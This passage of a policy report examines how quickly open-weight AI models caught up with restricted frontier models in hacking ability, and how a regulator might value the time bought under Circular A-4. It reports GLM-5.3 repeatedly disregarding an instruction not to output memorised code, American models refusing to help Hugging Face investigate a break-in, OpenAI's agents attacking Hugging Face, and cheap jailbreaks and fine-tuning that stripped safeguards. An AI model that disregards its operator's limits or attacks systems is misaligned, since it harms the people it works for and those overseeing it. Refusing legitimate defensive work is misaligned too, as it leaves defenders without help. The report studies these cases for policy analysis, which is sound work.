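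By Z.ai's own scores, which nobody had verified at the time, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws (84.5% to 83.8% on CyberGym) but was well behind at building attacks (54.4% to 78.0% on ExploitBench). In a timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The closed model also gained more from the extra four hours, completing 66 further tasks to GLM-5.3's 25.

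These comparisons are with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. In August, the buffer was closing for Mythos Preview's abilities but still open for Mythos 5's.

The way Z.ai built GLM-5.3 makes early warning harder. CNA reports that Z.ai kept GLM-5.2's base model and got the new cyber skills by training it further on longer and more varied tasks. GLM-5.2 had come out on June 16, only 59 days before GLM-5.3 was announced. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments can look for new capabilities by having developers register large training runs, but a regulator who watched only for new base models would have missed GLM-5.3. The case also comes close to Toner's worry about sudden improvements to models that people already have, because GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June.

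### September: the outside tests arrive

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, about 20 days after the weights came out, and Anthropic published its own on September 29. Both came too late to affect the release or warn anyone before it. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks.

According to Kumari, Anthropic counted 50 full exploits in 410 attempts by GLM-5.3 (12.2%) and 56 in 410 by Mythos Preview (13.7%). The 1.5-point difference is too small to show that either model is better. If all the attempts were independent, its margin of error would be about 4.6 points either way. The margin is probably wider, because 410 attempts at 41 flaws would mean ten tries at each, and tries at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together.

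The 12% is consistent with Z.ai's 54.4% on ExploitBench, because Z.ai's figure includes partial credit for steps toward an exploit, while Anthropic counted only finished exploits.

Anthropic also ran its own harder test, in which GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. In sessions with human researchers, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in device drivers. The smaller Flash model used public information about known Chrome flaws to build an exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. That is the most worrying result for people who update slowly, because it shows how little it can cost to build an attack on those who haven't yet installed a published fix.

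Fasano and colleagues found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, chose the tests and had already restricted Mythos Preview because it expected others to catch up soon, so these results support both its product and its earlier decision. Outside evidence also supports the main claims, though. CAISI reached a similar view of the model's ability, and the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks.

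Attacks that take many dependent steps were still much harder for someone relying on downloaded weights. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical.

Defenders who adopt GLM-5.3 cannot assume that it will follow their instructions. According to Help Net Security, Irregular told the model not to output code that it remembered from training, but the model repeatedly output such code to reach correct answers. A hospital that lets such a model examine its network needs to know that the model will stay within the hospital's limits. Irregular advised organisations to test this before giving the model wider access.

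### Why the reported lags differ

The starting date and the jump in ability at Mythos Preview may explain part of the difference between CAISI's lag for GLM-5.3 (about four months) and Epoch AI's (six to seven). The mix of skills tested also matters. By Z.ai's own scores, GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. Epoch's cyber index mostly measures exploit building, and would probably have shown a shorter lag if it had included more tests of finding flaws.

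The 143 days, or 4.7 months, run from a public announcement to a download. They happen to be close to CAISI's estimate, but neither figure is the length of the defenders' buffer. CAISI notes that when the American and British institutes compared Kimi K3 with closed US models, they switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure maximum ability. An attacker using the public versions would have had less help than the models gave in those tests, so comparing raw ability understates how much the open release changed for attackers.

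### What the case cannot show

No law required Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview in April. Its decision shows that a company can restrict a model and use the time. It doesn't show that a rule would make a less willing company do the same, or that defenders chosen under a rule would work as hard. Washington's action on Fable 5 in June shows that the government could sometimes limit access even without a general frontier rule.

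We also can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone. It probably would have added safeguards to a public Mythos Preview, and attackers would have got around some of them, so the fair comparison is with a release of that kind. OpenAI's models were also close behind. Axios reported that by June OpenAI had made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive and that the model outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. If Anthropic had never started Glasswing, some of the project's partners might have searched the same code with OpenAI's model a few weeks later.

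Mozilla's 423 fixes in April could have come from Mythos, other AI tools or ordinary work. To credit them to the restriction, one would need to know how many Mozilla would have published by August without it.

Attacks are also hard to count. Anthropic and Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in isolated or simulated environments, so their results measure the model's ability, not the harm it has done. Z.ai can't monitor downloaded copies, and a victim may have no way to tell which model wrote the code used in an attack. Few attacks publicly linked to GLM-5.3 would therefore be weak evidence that the buffer had worked, and a sudden rise in attacks would be weak evidence that GLM-5.3 had caused it.

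At most, the case shows that in about five months, defenders with a restricted model found thousands of flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first. Fixing them was much slower, at least in software with few maintainers, and a good share of users were probably still exposed when the weights came out.

### Slower defences in biology

Defences are easier to deploy in software than in biology, because developers can copy a patch to a million machines at almost no cost. For biology, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She isn't a biosecurity expert and offers these as a sketch. All of these measures need laboratories, factories or agreements between many organisations.

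In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check the sequence and the customer before shipping. Bernardi and colleagues' term for this kind of measure is avoidance, since it keeps a would-be attacker from getting materials. Screening needs wide participation to work, because an attacker turned away by nine suppliers can order from a tenth that doesn't screen. Software patching differs in this respect, since a hospital that installs a patch is safer even if other hospitals don't.

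| Task | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Turning a published software fix into an attack with a model's help | 30 minutes (The Decoder) |
| Writing and distributing an open-source patch | hours, at best (Tom's Hardware) |
| Getting a finished fix to the average user | about 80 days (CTech) |
| From the announcement of Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3's weights | about 143 days |
| Updating the US framework for DNA screening | unfinished a year after the deadline (CSIS) |

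The American screening update was late by more than twice the length of the Mythos buffer. That delay was only in revising the rules, which suppliers would then have had to follow.

Defenders have some advantages in biology. A stockpile of masks doesn't show an attacker where the weak point is, whereas a software fix can. Masks and broad vaccines also protect against natural outbreaks and pathogens nobody has thought of, so governments can pay for them without waiting for a particular model. Toner thought the buffer had already opened for models that help novices make known pathogens, because company tests had made the forecast clear enough. Nobody has measured when that buffer closes, and for written advice it may have closed already.

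A short buffer can help even a defence that won't be ready until years after the open release. Suppose a vaccine programme takes three years, and a government would start it only when the dangerous model became available for download. If the government instead starts at the first warning, 143 days earlier, the vaccine arrives 143 days earlier, and people are exposed for less time after the release. This depends on the government having money already set aside and starting work when the warning comes, because every month it spends deciding shortens the 143-day gain.

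## Counting time bought under Circular A-4

A federal agency writing a frontier AI rule would normally have to estimate the value of the time it buys and compare that with the rule's cost. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, explains how to make such comparisons in Circular A-4. The circular predates modern AI, but an analyst who followed it properly would have to forecast when open-weight models will catch up.

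Circular A-4 doesn't apply to Congress or state legislatures. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, an agency writing regulations to carry it out would have to analyse them. Under OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025), its main analysis would have to compare the regulations with the world before the statute. The agency would therefore be estimating the costs and benefits of a decision Congress had already made.

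### Which version is in force

OMB issued Circular A-4 on September 17, 2003, and left it unchanged for twenty years. The Biden administration published a revision on November 9, 2023, and began applying it on March 1, 2024, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the revision set a default discount rate of 2% and kept a recommendation on distributional weighting, which counts a dollar as worth more when it goes to a poorer person.

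The revision lasted less than a year. On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), directing OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, reports that OMB has done so. OMB's *Circulars*, a list on the White House website, shows the 2023 version, but its newest entry dates from December 2023, so the list is probably out of date. The 2003 text is almost certainly in force.

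OMB also publishes discount rates for a separate circular, A-94, which covers federal programmes. OMB (2026) updated those rates in March and stated that they do not apply to regulatory analysis.

Trump's order also requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to name ten existing ones to repeal, and the savings from repealing them must cover the new regulation's cost. Large benefits don't exempt a regulation from this requirement.

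National security regulations are exempt, but OMB defines them narrowly. A benefit-cost analysis must show that better security is the regulation's main direct benefit. For most binding rules, the agency and OMB's regulatory review office must also agree that there is good cause to skip public notice and comment. A short lag could help an agency argue that there is good cause, since a comment period of several months might use up most of the time the rule was supposed to buy.

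### A baseline with release dates in it

The 2003 text defines the baseline as the agency's best assessment of how the world would look without the rule. For a frontier AI rule, that assessment has to include a forecast of when each dangerous capability will become available for download. Analysts sometimes assume that the world without the rule will resemble the present, which is reasonable for a rule on ladder safety but not for one on frontier AI.

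For each capability, the analyst needs to estimate when attackers would get it with and without the rule. The time bought is the difference between those dates. Today's measured lag can inform these estimates but can't replace them, because a rule can change the lag without changing when attackers get the capability.

The baseline also includes precautions that developers would take anyway. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without any law requiring it. If it would do the same with its next model, the analyst shouldn't count the months of protection as a benefit of a rule requiring the restriction, or the lost sales as a cost. Similarly, a federal rule that repeated California's existing duties for the same companies would add little cost and little safety.

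Agencies can use more than one baseline when several are reasonable and the choice matters. For an AI rule, an agency might assume in one baseline that Chinese developers publish their strongest models, as they did in the summer of 2026, and in another that they withhold the models that are best at hacking. The rule's estimated effects could differ greatly between the two.

### An end date for each benefit

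Under the 2003 text, an analysis should run far enough into the future to capture all significant benefits and costs. Ten years might be a sensible period for a frontier AI rule, but some benefits may end sooner. For example, the benefit of keeping a hacking capability from attackers mostly ends when an equally capable open-weight model comes out. The analyst therefore needs to count the benefit for each capability level separately, with its own start and end dates.

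Sometimes it is more realistic to model a rule's benefit as declining over time than as ending on a single date, because open-weight models can catch up on short hacking tasks before they catch up on long attacks. Suppose open-weight models bring half of a capability's hazard after four months and the other half after eight. The rule then prevents as much harm as one that blocks the whole hazard for six months, because the four months at half strength count as two.

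Analysts should count the benefit of reducing accident risk inside AI companies on a separate line, for as long as companies obey the rule. If better containment lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident by only 0.01 percentage points, it saves an expected $100 million a year, or $1 billion over ten years before discounting. An analyst who stopped counting all benefits when open-weight models caught up would miss most of that.

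### The break-even hazard

Nobody knows the hazard rate well enough to calculate the benefit of a rule with confidence. For benefits that an agency can't quantify, the 2003 Circular A-4 recommends break-even analysis, also called threshold analysis, in which the analyst works out the smallest benefits that would still cover the costs.

Take the simplest version of the exposure formula. A rule costs $C$ for each capability level, removes a share $e$ of the hazard, delays attackers by $L$ years and protects against a loss of $D$. Its benefit equals its cost when the yearly hazard is

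$$h^* = \frac{C}{e \times L \times D}$$

Suppose the rule costs $1 billion per capability level and halves the hazard of a $1 trillion loss. These figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Delay the analyst assumes | Hazard at which the rule breaks even |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.6% a year |
| 6 months | 0.4% a year |
| 8 months | 0.3% a year |
| 10 years (ignoring open-weight models) | 0.02% a year |

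All four rows describe the same total risk. The rule breaks even if the chance of the catastrophe during the delay would be 0.2% without it, because halving that chance saves $1 billion. The yearly hazard needed to reach 0.2% is twenty times higher for a six-month delay than for a ten-year one.

The mistake in the last row can reverse the decision. If the true hazard is 0.1% a year, an analyst who assumes ten years finds a benefit of $5 billion and recommends the rule. With a six-month delay, the benefit is $0.25 billion, a quarter of the rule's cost.

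Uncertainty about the length of the lag matters much less than whether the analysis treats the benefit as temporary. Researchers in 2026 measured lags of four to eight months, and the threshold only doubles over that range, from 0.3% to 0.6%.

An agency can also state the threshold as an expected loss per year, so that it doesn't have to separate the hazard from the size of the catastrophe. For a six-month delay, the expected loss from the added risk has to be at least $4 billion a year. The bioterrorism estimate of about $100 billion a year is 25 times that. If the estimate were right and a rule removed half the risk, a delay of about one week would cover the $1 billion cost. But the biological lag could already be close to zero for written advice, and a rule that delays nobody has no misuse benefit, however high the hazard is.

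The survey of biology and biosecurity experts supports the same conclusion. The median expert thought that several hypothetical AI abilities would raise the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic by 1.2 percentage points, which is above the threshold for every lag in the table. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost about $830 billion at the value per death implied by the bioterrorism estimate, so the comparison with a $1 trillion loss is fair. However, the 1.2-point increase is a guess about abilities that the experts were asked to imagine.

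Circular A-4 also affects which losses count. Under the 2003 text, agencies should focus on effects on people in the United States and report effects abroad separately. If only a quarter of a $1 trillion loss fell on Americans, the threshold for a six-month delay would rise from 0.4% to 1.6% a year. For a worldwide epidemic, whether to count losses abroad could matter more than whether the lag is four or eight months.

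The threshold is lower if the rule also brings forward defences that outlast the lag. In the earlier example, a defence removes a quarter of the later hazard and arrives three years sooner. Including it lowers the threshold for a six-month delay from 0.4% to 0.1%. An agency that claimed this benefit would need evidence that the defence would arrive three years later without the rule.

### Costs that continue after the benefit

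The example treats the cost as a single payment of $1 billion. A real rule would probably impose some of its costs every year, even after attackers can download the capability.

Suppose refusals, monitoring and audits for one capability cost $200 million a year, and the delay is six months. If the duty lasts ten years, the present value of its cost at a 7% discount rate is about $1.4 billion, and the rule needs a hazard of 0.56% a year to break even. If the duty ends when the open-weight model comes out, the cost is about $100 million and the break-even hazard falls to 0.04% a year. The benefit from reducing misuse during the lag is the same in both cases.

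This is a good argument for letting some duties expire, but a closed model's refusals may still stop casual misusers who would never set up a downloaded model, and the analyst should count that benefit. The monitoring team probably also works on newer capabilities, so ending one duty may save much less than its share of the budget. Someone would also have to decide when an open-weight model had caught up, which can be disputed. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind in cyber ability, while Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind.

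An agency could instead repeal the old duties later. OMB would count only the costs that companies avoid after the repeal, and generally no more than the agency had originally projected. The repeal could help offset the cost of a new regulation under the ten-for-one requirement, so an agency would have some incentive to remove duties that no longer reduce risk much.

The rule's costs also include the value of what it prevents people from doing. Suppose a three-month testing period delays the release of a model that would be worth $10 billion a year more to customers and its developer than the alternatives. The delay adds $2.5 billion to the cost and raises the six-month threshold from 0.4% to 1.4%. Safeguards that don't delay release avoid this cost, but they inconvenience honest users.

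### Scenarios, including one in which open releases stop

The 2003 text calls for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty when a rule has economic effects of $1 billion or more a year. A rule that cost $1 billion per capability level would reach that threshold if one new level arrived each year.

Such an analysis would normally give each possible lag a probability. Suppose the analyst gives a 30% chance to a lag of four months, 40% to six months and 20% to eight. The remaining 10% goes to a scenario in which China restricts open releases, nobody replaces them and attackers have to wait five years. The average delay is then 11.2 months, which gives a break-even hazard of about 0.21% a year. Without the last scenario, the average would be 5.8 months and the break-even hazard about 0.42% a year.

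More than half of the average delay comes from a scenario with a 10% probability. A reader who saw only the 0.21% figure would not know how heavily the rule's value depends on decisions in Beijing and on the guess that a halt would last five years rather than two. American open-weight models such as Amazon's Ergo make a complete halt look less likely.

It would be better to report the threshold for each scenario separately, which the 2003 text allows when the science is too uncertain to say how likely each scenario is. A useful set would include lags of three, four, six and eight months and a five-year halt. The three-month lag is close to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93 days. The threshold would range from 0.8% a year for the three-month lag to 0.04% for the halt. The set should also include a theft that puts the weights online at once, in which case no hazard is high enough for the misuse benefit to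 cover the cost.

### Discount rates and earlier federal analyses of delay

Agencies that follow the 2003 text calculate results at two discount rates, 3% and 7%. The choice of rate hardly matters for harm avoided during a six-month lag, since even the 7% rate lowers the benefit by less than 2%.

The discount rate matters much more if the rule only postpones a catastrophe. Postponing a certain $1 trillion loss by six months is worth about $9.9 billion at the 2% rate in the 2023 revision. That is about two-thirds of its value at 3% and less than a third of its value at 7%, the rates in the 2003 text. Going back to the 2003 text therefore makes postponement look more valuable and lasting defences less valuable. A billion dollars of protection thirty years from now is worth $552 million today at 2% but $131 million at 7%. The 2003 text does let agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when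 a rule has important effects on future generations.

Federal officials already use this arithmetic to value delayed costs. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OMB's regulatory review office (OIRA), discounts all costs to 2024 at 7% a year. An ongoing cost of $200 million counts as $187 million if it begins in 2025 and $175 million if it begins in 2026, so each year of delay reduces it by about 6.5%. The method also works for a catastrophe that is certain to happen later. But it would undervalue a rule that makes the catastrophe less likely ever to happen, because it treats a delayed cost as one that will still occur in full.

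The Bureau of Land Management provides a closer precedent. In 2017, it postponed most requirements of its rule on wasted methane from oil and gas wells by about a year. Its analysts compared the costs and benefits of the original schedule with those of the later one. Operators would save money by complying later, but more methane would escape in the meantime.

In that case the government was delaying a protection, whereas a frontier AI rule would delay a danger. The same method still applies. An analyst sets out what happens each year with and without the delay, then counts the differences, including harm that happens only during the delay. But the bureau's numbers were much easier to estimate, because its analysts could work from existing wells and equipment, while nobody has a record of AI-enabled catastrophes from which to calculate a yearly rate.

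### The case against using numbers

Some people would therefore leave the hazard out of the analysis. The Environmental Protection Agency took a similar position on air pollution in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). It stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its emissions rules while it looked for other methods, because it thought the figures implied more certainty than the evidence supported. It would still estimate how much pollution the rules prevented.

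The argument is stronger for AI than for air pollution, where researchers have decades of health data. For a six-month delay, an agency that wants a frontier AI rule could assume a hazard of 1% a year and report a benefit of $2.5 billion, while an agency that opposes the rule could assume 0.01% and report $25 million. Both figures would look equally official, and nobody could prove either one wrong.

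Leaving the benefit blank may lead readers to treat it as zero. After the EPA's change, the New York Times ran a headline accusing the agency of valuing human life at "Zero Dollars". The costs of an AI rule would still appear in full, since companies can report what they spend on audits.

Break-even analysis lets the agency publish a number without claiming to know the hazard. The agency can say that the benefits of a rule with a six-month delay exceed its costs if the hazard is above 0.4% a year, and readers can judge whether the hazard is that high. The Department of Homeland Security has used the same approach for counterterrorism rules, where analysts also can't say how many attacks a rule will prevent. Because the assumed delay is stated, critics can also recalculate the threshold with a different one.

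Congress doesn't have to make its decision this way. According to Mondaq, the Clean Air Act directs the EPA to set air pollution standards without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of better health. Congress could likewise require AI companies to secure their weights or contain their models during tests, regardless of the results of an agency's analysis. The agency would still have to do the analysis, but mostly to inform the choices the statute left open.

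Break-even analysis also can't settle a dispute when the threshold falls in the middle of informed estimates. If credible estimates of the hazard run from 0.01% to 1% a year and the threshold is 0.4%, informed people can still disagree about whether the rule is worth its cost. Mistakenly assuming a ten-year delay lowers the threshold to 0.02%, and almost everyone in that range would then conclude that the rule was worth its cost.

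## Whether covering open-weight models would make the reduction last

Legislators could try to make a rule's protection last longer than four to eight months by covering open-weight models as well. This could delay when people can download a dangerous capability, or reduce the harm they do with it afterwards. In the earlier benefit formula, the first effect raises $L$, the length of the delay, and the second raises $q$, the share of the later hazard that defences remove.

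One country will find it hard to postpone the date alone, because attackers can use whichever capable model comes out first. If $n$ developers would publish a capability on dates $T_1$ to $T_n$, people can download it from

$$T = \min(T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n)$$

Holding back one developer changes $T$ only if that developer would have published first, and it can delay $T$ only until the next developer publishes. The table uses invented dates and assumes a duty that delays every covered release by three months.

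| Planned releases | Download date if only the US has the duty | Download date if the US and China both have it |
|---|---|---|
| American July 1, Chinese August 15 | August 15 (six weeks gained) | October 1 (three months gained) |
| Chinese July 1, American August 15 | July 1 (nothing gained) | October 1 (three months gained) |
| Chinese July 1, American August 15, French September 1 | July 1 (nothing gained) | September 1 (two months gained) |

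At the end of 2026, a Chinese developer had the most capable open-weight model, so a duty that held back Amazon's weaker Ergo would not have delayed attackers. The duty would start to matter if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, because an American model might then be the first open-weight model to reach a given capability.

### Duties on American developers before release

Testing a model doesn't delay anything unless a bad result has consequences, such as a ban on publishing the weights until the developer removes the dangerous ability. Anthropic wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, covering cyber, biological and alignment risks. It rejects a blanket ban on open weights and, according to PPC Land, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) also asked developers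 to publish a summary of their test results, which can warn defenders but doesn't stop a release.

Closed developers stand to benefit commercially from closer scrutiny of open-weight rivals, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out. Even-handed testing wouldn't fully remove that advantage. Tse and colleagues argue that the capability level that triggers concern should be lower for open-weight models, because a closed developer's monitoring can reduce some of the risk after release. That makes sense for safety, but it would let a closed developer sell a model when an open-weight competitor could not publish an equally capable one.

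Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers of access in *Beyond the Binary*, with developers opening a model further only as they demonstrate that it is safe. They note that without a common standard, one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A federal duty could set that standard for American companies. It could also require what Casper and colleagues call staged deployment, in which a developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses and only then decides whether to publish the weights. Z.ai voluntarily did a short version of this when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. If another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model during the wait, waiting no longer delays when that level of capability becomes openly available, though defenders may still have learned something from the first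 model.

The tests would have to include versions of the model that someone has deliberately altered. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that removing a model's safeguards takes negligible computing power, so the people who do it fall far below any legal threshold based on training compute. A duty can bind the original developer but not everyone who modifies the model later. Some duties are incompatible with open weights. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, US lawmakers proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). Nobody can switch off downloaded copies, so an open-weight developer might be able to comply only by not publishing the weights.

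Mandatory testing would also need more testers. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the American testing centre's yearly budget at $15 million and that of the UK's AISI at almost $90 million. The American budget would come to about $250,000 for each of the 59 notable models that American developers released in 2025, although only some would need serious testing.

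In China, Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' cyber functions after Beijing proposed export limits. This is the best evidence that developers will change a model before publishing it when their own government might block its release. No comparable US requirement has been in force long enough to show the same effect.

### The Manhattan Institute's trade

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes an incentive rather than a legal duty. The leading American AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, when they work together against threats such as theft and distillation. Under the proposal, companies would get this protection if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations.

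Cooperation against distillation could slow foreign developers and so delay the date when dangerous capabilities can be downloaded. The scheduled releases of American open-weight models could bring that date forward, since those models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones. The net effect depends on whether evaluators catch dangerous capabilities before release. If an American open-weight model were the first with a dangerous hacking skill and the evaluators missed it, the policy would have given attackers that skill early.

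The Manhattan Institute accepts that few models would be strong enough to compete and could also be published safely and without harming their developers' intellectual property. Its main aim is to move ordinary users from Chinese models to American ones. That could make those users' own systems safer, but attackers would still choose whichever model was most useful to them.

### Limits on foreign models inside the United States

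In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems and not to buy them. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes this to a notice from the US Department of Energy, which cited supply-chain and data-security risks. The Trump administration had been weighing sanctions on Chinese open-weight developers since at least July, according to AsiaOne. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes a months-long argument in Washington over whether to ban or restrict Chinese models.

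Such limits apply to American agencies, companies and model hosts. They don't postpone the download date, because the weights stay available on servers abroad. A procurement rule won't deter a criminal planning an attack on a hospital from downloading them there.

They can reduce a different harm. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 CAISI evaluation in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. An agency avoids that danger for as long as it obeys the order not to use those models, whatever happens to the capability lag. But the order doesn't protect the agency from outsiders who use the same models to attack it. Open weights also don't necessarily make a model this easy to hijack, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the evaluation.

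A wider ban would be hard to enforce because developers build new models on top of old ones, and an American host might not know which of its models the ban covered. Hugging Face hosts more than 151,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. When the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026, its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

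Banning American companies from hosting the largest Chinese models would inconvenience attackers who lack their own hardware. They could still use a foreign host, or rent servers and load the weights themselves, and American hosts would then lose the chance to notice them.

Chip restrictions work differently, because they can slow the foreign developer and so delay the release itself. On November 16, the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Any effect on the lag would take months to appear.

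### The case for leaving open weights alone

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on July 24, 2026. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2. The later signatories included OpenAI, which Axios had described in July as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

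The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry distinct risks but oppose banning them. They argue that relying only on closed models creates single points of failure, while openness lets many researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards (summarised in Ergocun 2026, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*). They want the government to pay for shared datasets, evaluation methods and access to computing power. They also have money at stake, as wider use of open-weight models could increase sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia (Shepard 2026, in Fortune).

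Closed models also pose risks. The most serious AI break-in of the summer came from OpenAI's unreleased models, and Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate it after American models refused to help. This is good evidence that refusals can obstruct defenders in an emergency, but weaker evidence for publishing every frontier model, because a closed developer could have solved the problem by giving verified investigators a version with fewer refusals. However, Hugging Face would then have needed that developer's permission and might have had to send it sensitive data about the attack.

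Open weights also benefit research. Some studies of how models work internally need direct access to the weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Many of these studies could use a year-old model, but delaying the publication of weights would hold up research on the newest dangerous abilities.

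Open weights also lower prices, because any company with servers can offer the same model. In the autumn of 2026, DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million tokens of output from V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model. Hospitals and other organisations with private data can run an open-weight model without sending that data to an outside company. Tse and colleagues add that people can adapt open weights to languages that large developers neglect. A proper analysis would count the loss of these benefits against any restriction, including a temporary one.

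### Do restrictions push users out of sight?

Gomes argues that restriction can make the world less safe. If people lose legitimate access to open-weight models and get no supervised alternative, he expects them to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western regulation, where auditors see less.

He cites a smuggling network that, according to US prosecutors, moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, in which 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

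Both findings show that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion cancels the benefit. The smuggling case concerns hardware, and the survey concerns employees who use public AI services against company policy, not attackers who run downloaded models. Neither measures how many people obeyed. The argument also depends on users having been visible before the restriction. People who used an open-weight model through a host that keeps records were visible, but those who ran it on a private server were not.

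The claim is therefore more convincing against a ban on American hosting than against a duty to test a model before its release. Anthropic made a related argument when the US government restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in June. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate because other models, including GPT-5.5, already had the capability in question.

### An agreement with China

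If China and the United States both required tests before release and delayed models that failed, the download date would be later even if a Chinese developer were ahead. A forbidden release would be easier to detect than most arms control violations, because a developer can't secretly publish a model for everyone to download, whereas a government can hide a weapon. Each side would soon notice such a release, but too late to reverse it. Checking that the other side had tested its models honestly would be harder, since testing happens inside companies.

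For the reduction to last, the rule would have to cover nearly every capable developer. If five developers can each produce the dangerous model and each has an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is $0.9^5$, or 59%. A developer in a third country could also publish such a model first, as in the last row of the table. France's Mistral, for example, is known for its open-weight models.

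The talks had produced nothing this specific by late November 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", the Trump administration's name for talks on AI, with a meeting due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. On November 10, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

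Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to addressing release when he said that the United States expected to exchange best practices with China for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The quotation comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Exchanging practices could improve tests, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to run them or to withhold a model that failed. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on November 17 that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

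Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and the next day Trump announced that they had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, says he didn't specify what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That commitment doesn't affect open-weight releases, and according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. VOA also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so a binding treaty looks unlikely soon. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal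 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Both countries also lack some of the institutions an agreement would need. Lee and Hedlin note that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China's internet regulator has recently required safety tests and ways to trace models, but China has no central AI safety body, and several ministries share the work.

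Hedlin argues that the United States would negotiate from a better position if it had frontier open-weight models of its own. Both countries would then be giving up something similar, and China would have less reason to suspect that the proposed rules were meant to cripple its industry. The argument is plausible, but developing those models would first increase the number of developers who could publish a dangerous one.

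China may move the date without an agreement. Its proposed export licences would cover the largest models, and Homeland Security News Wire reports that the country's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models.

### Filtering the training data

Unlike monitoring, filtering dangerous material out of the training data still works after someone downloads the weights, because an attacker has to train the model on the missing material.

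Refusals give much weaker protection. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's service for customising models to undo a closed model's safety training, with ten examples and less than $0.20 of computing. OpenAI can restrict that service, but nobody can stop people from retraining a model they have downloaded.

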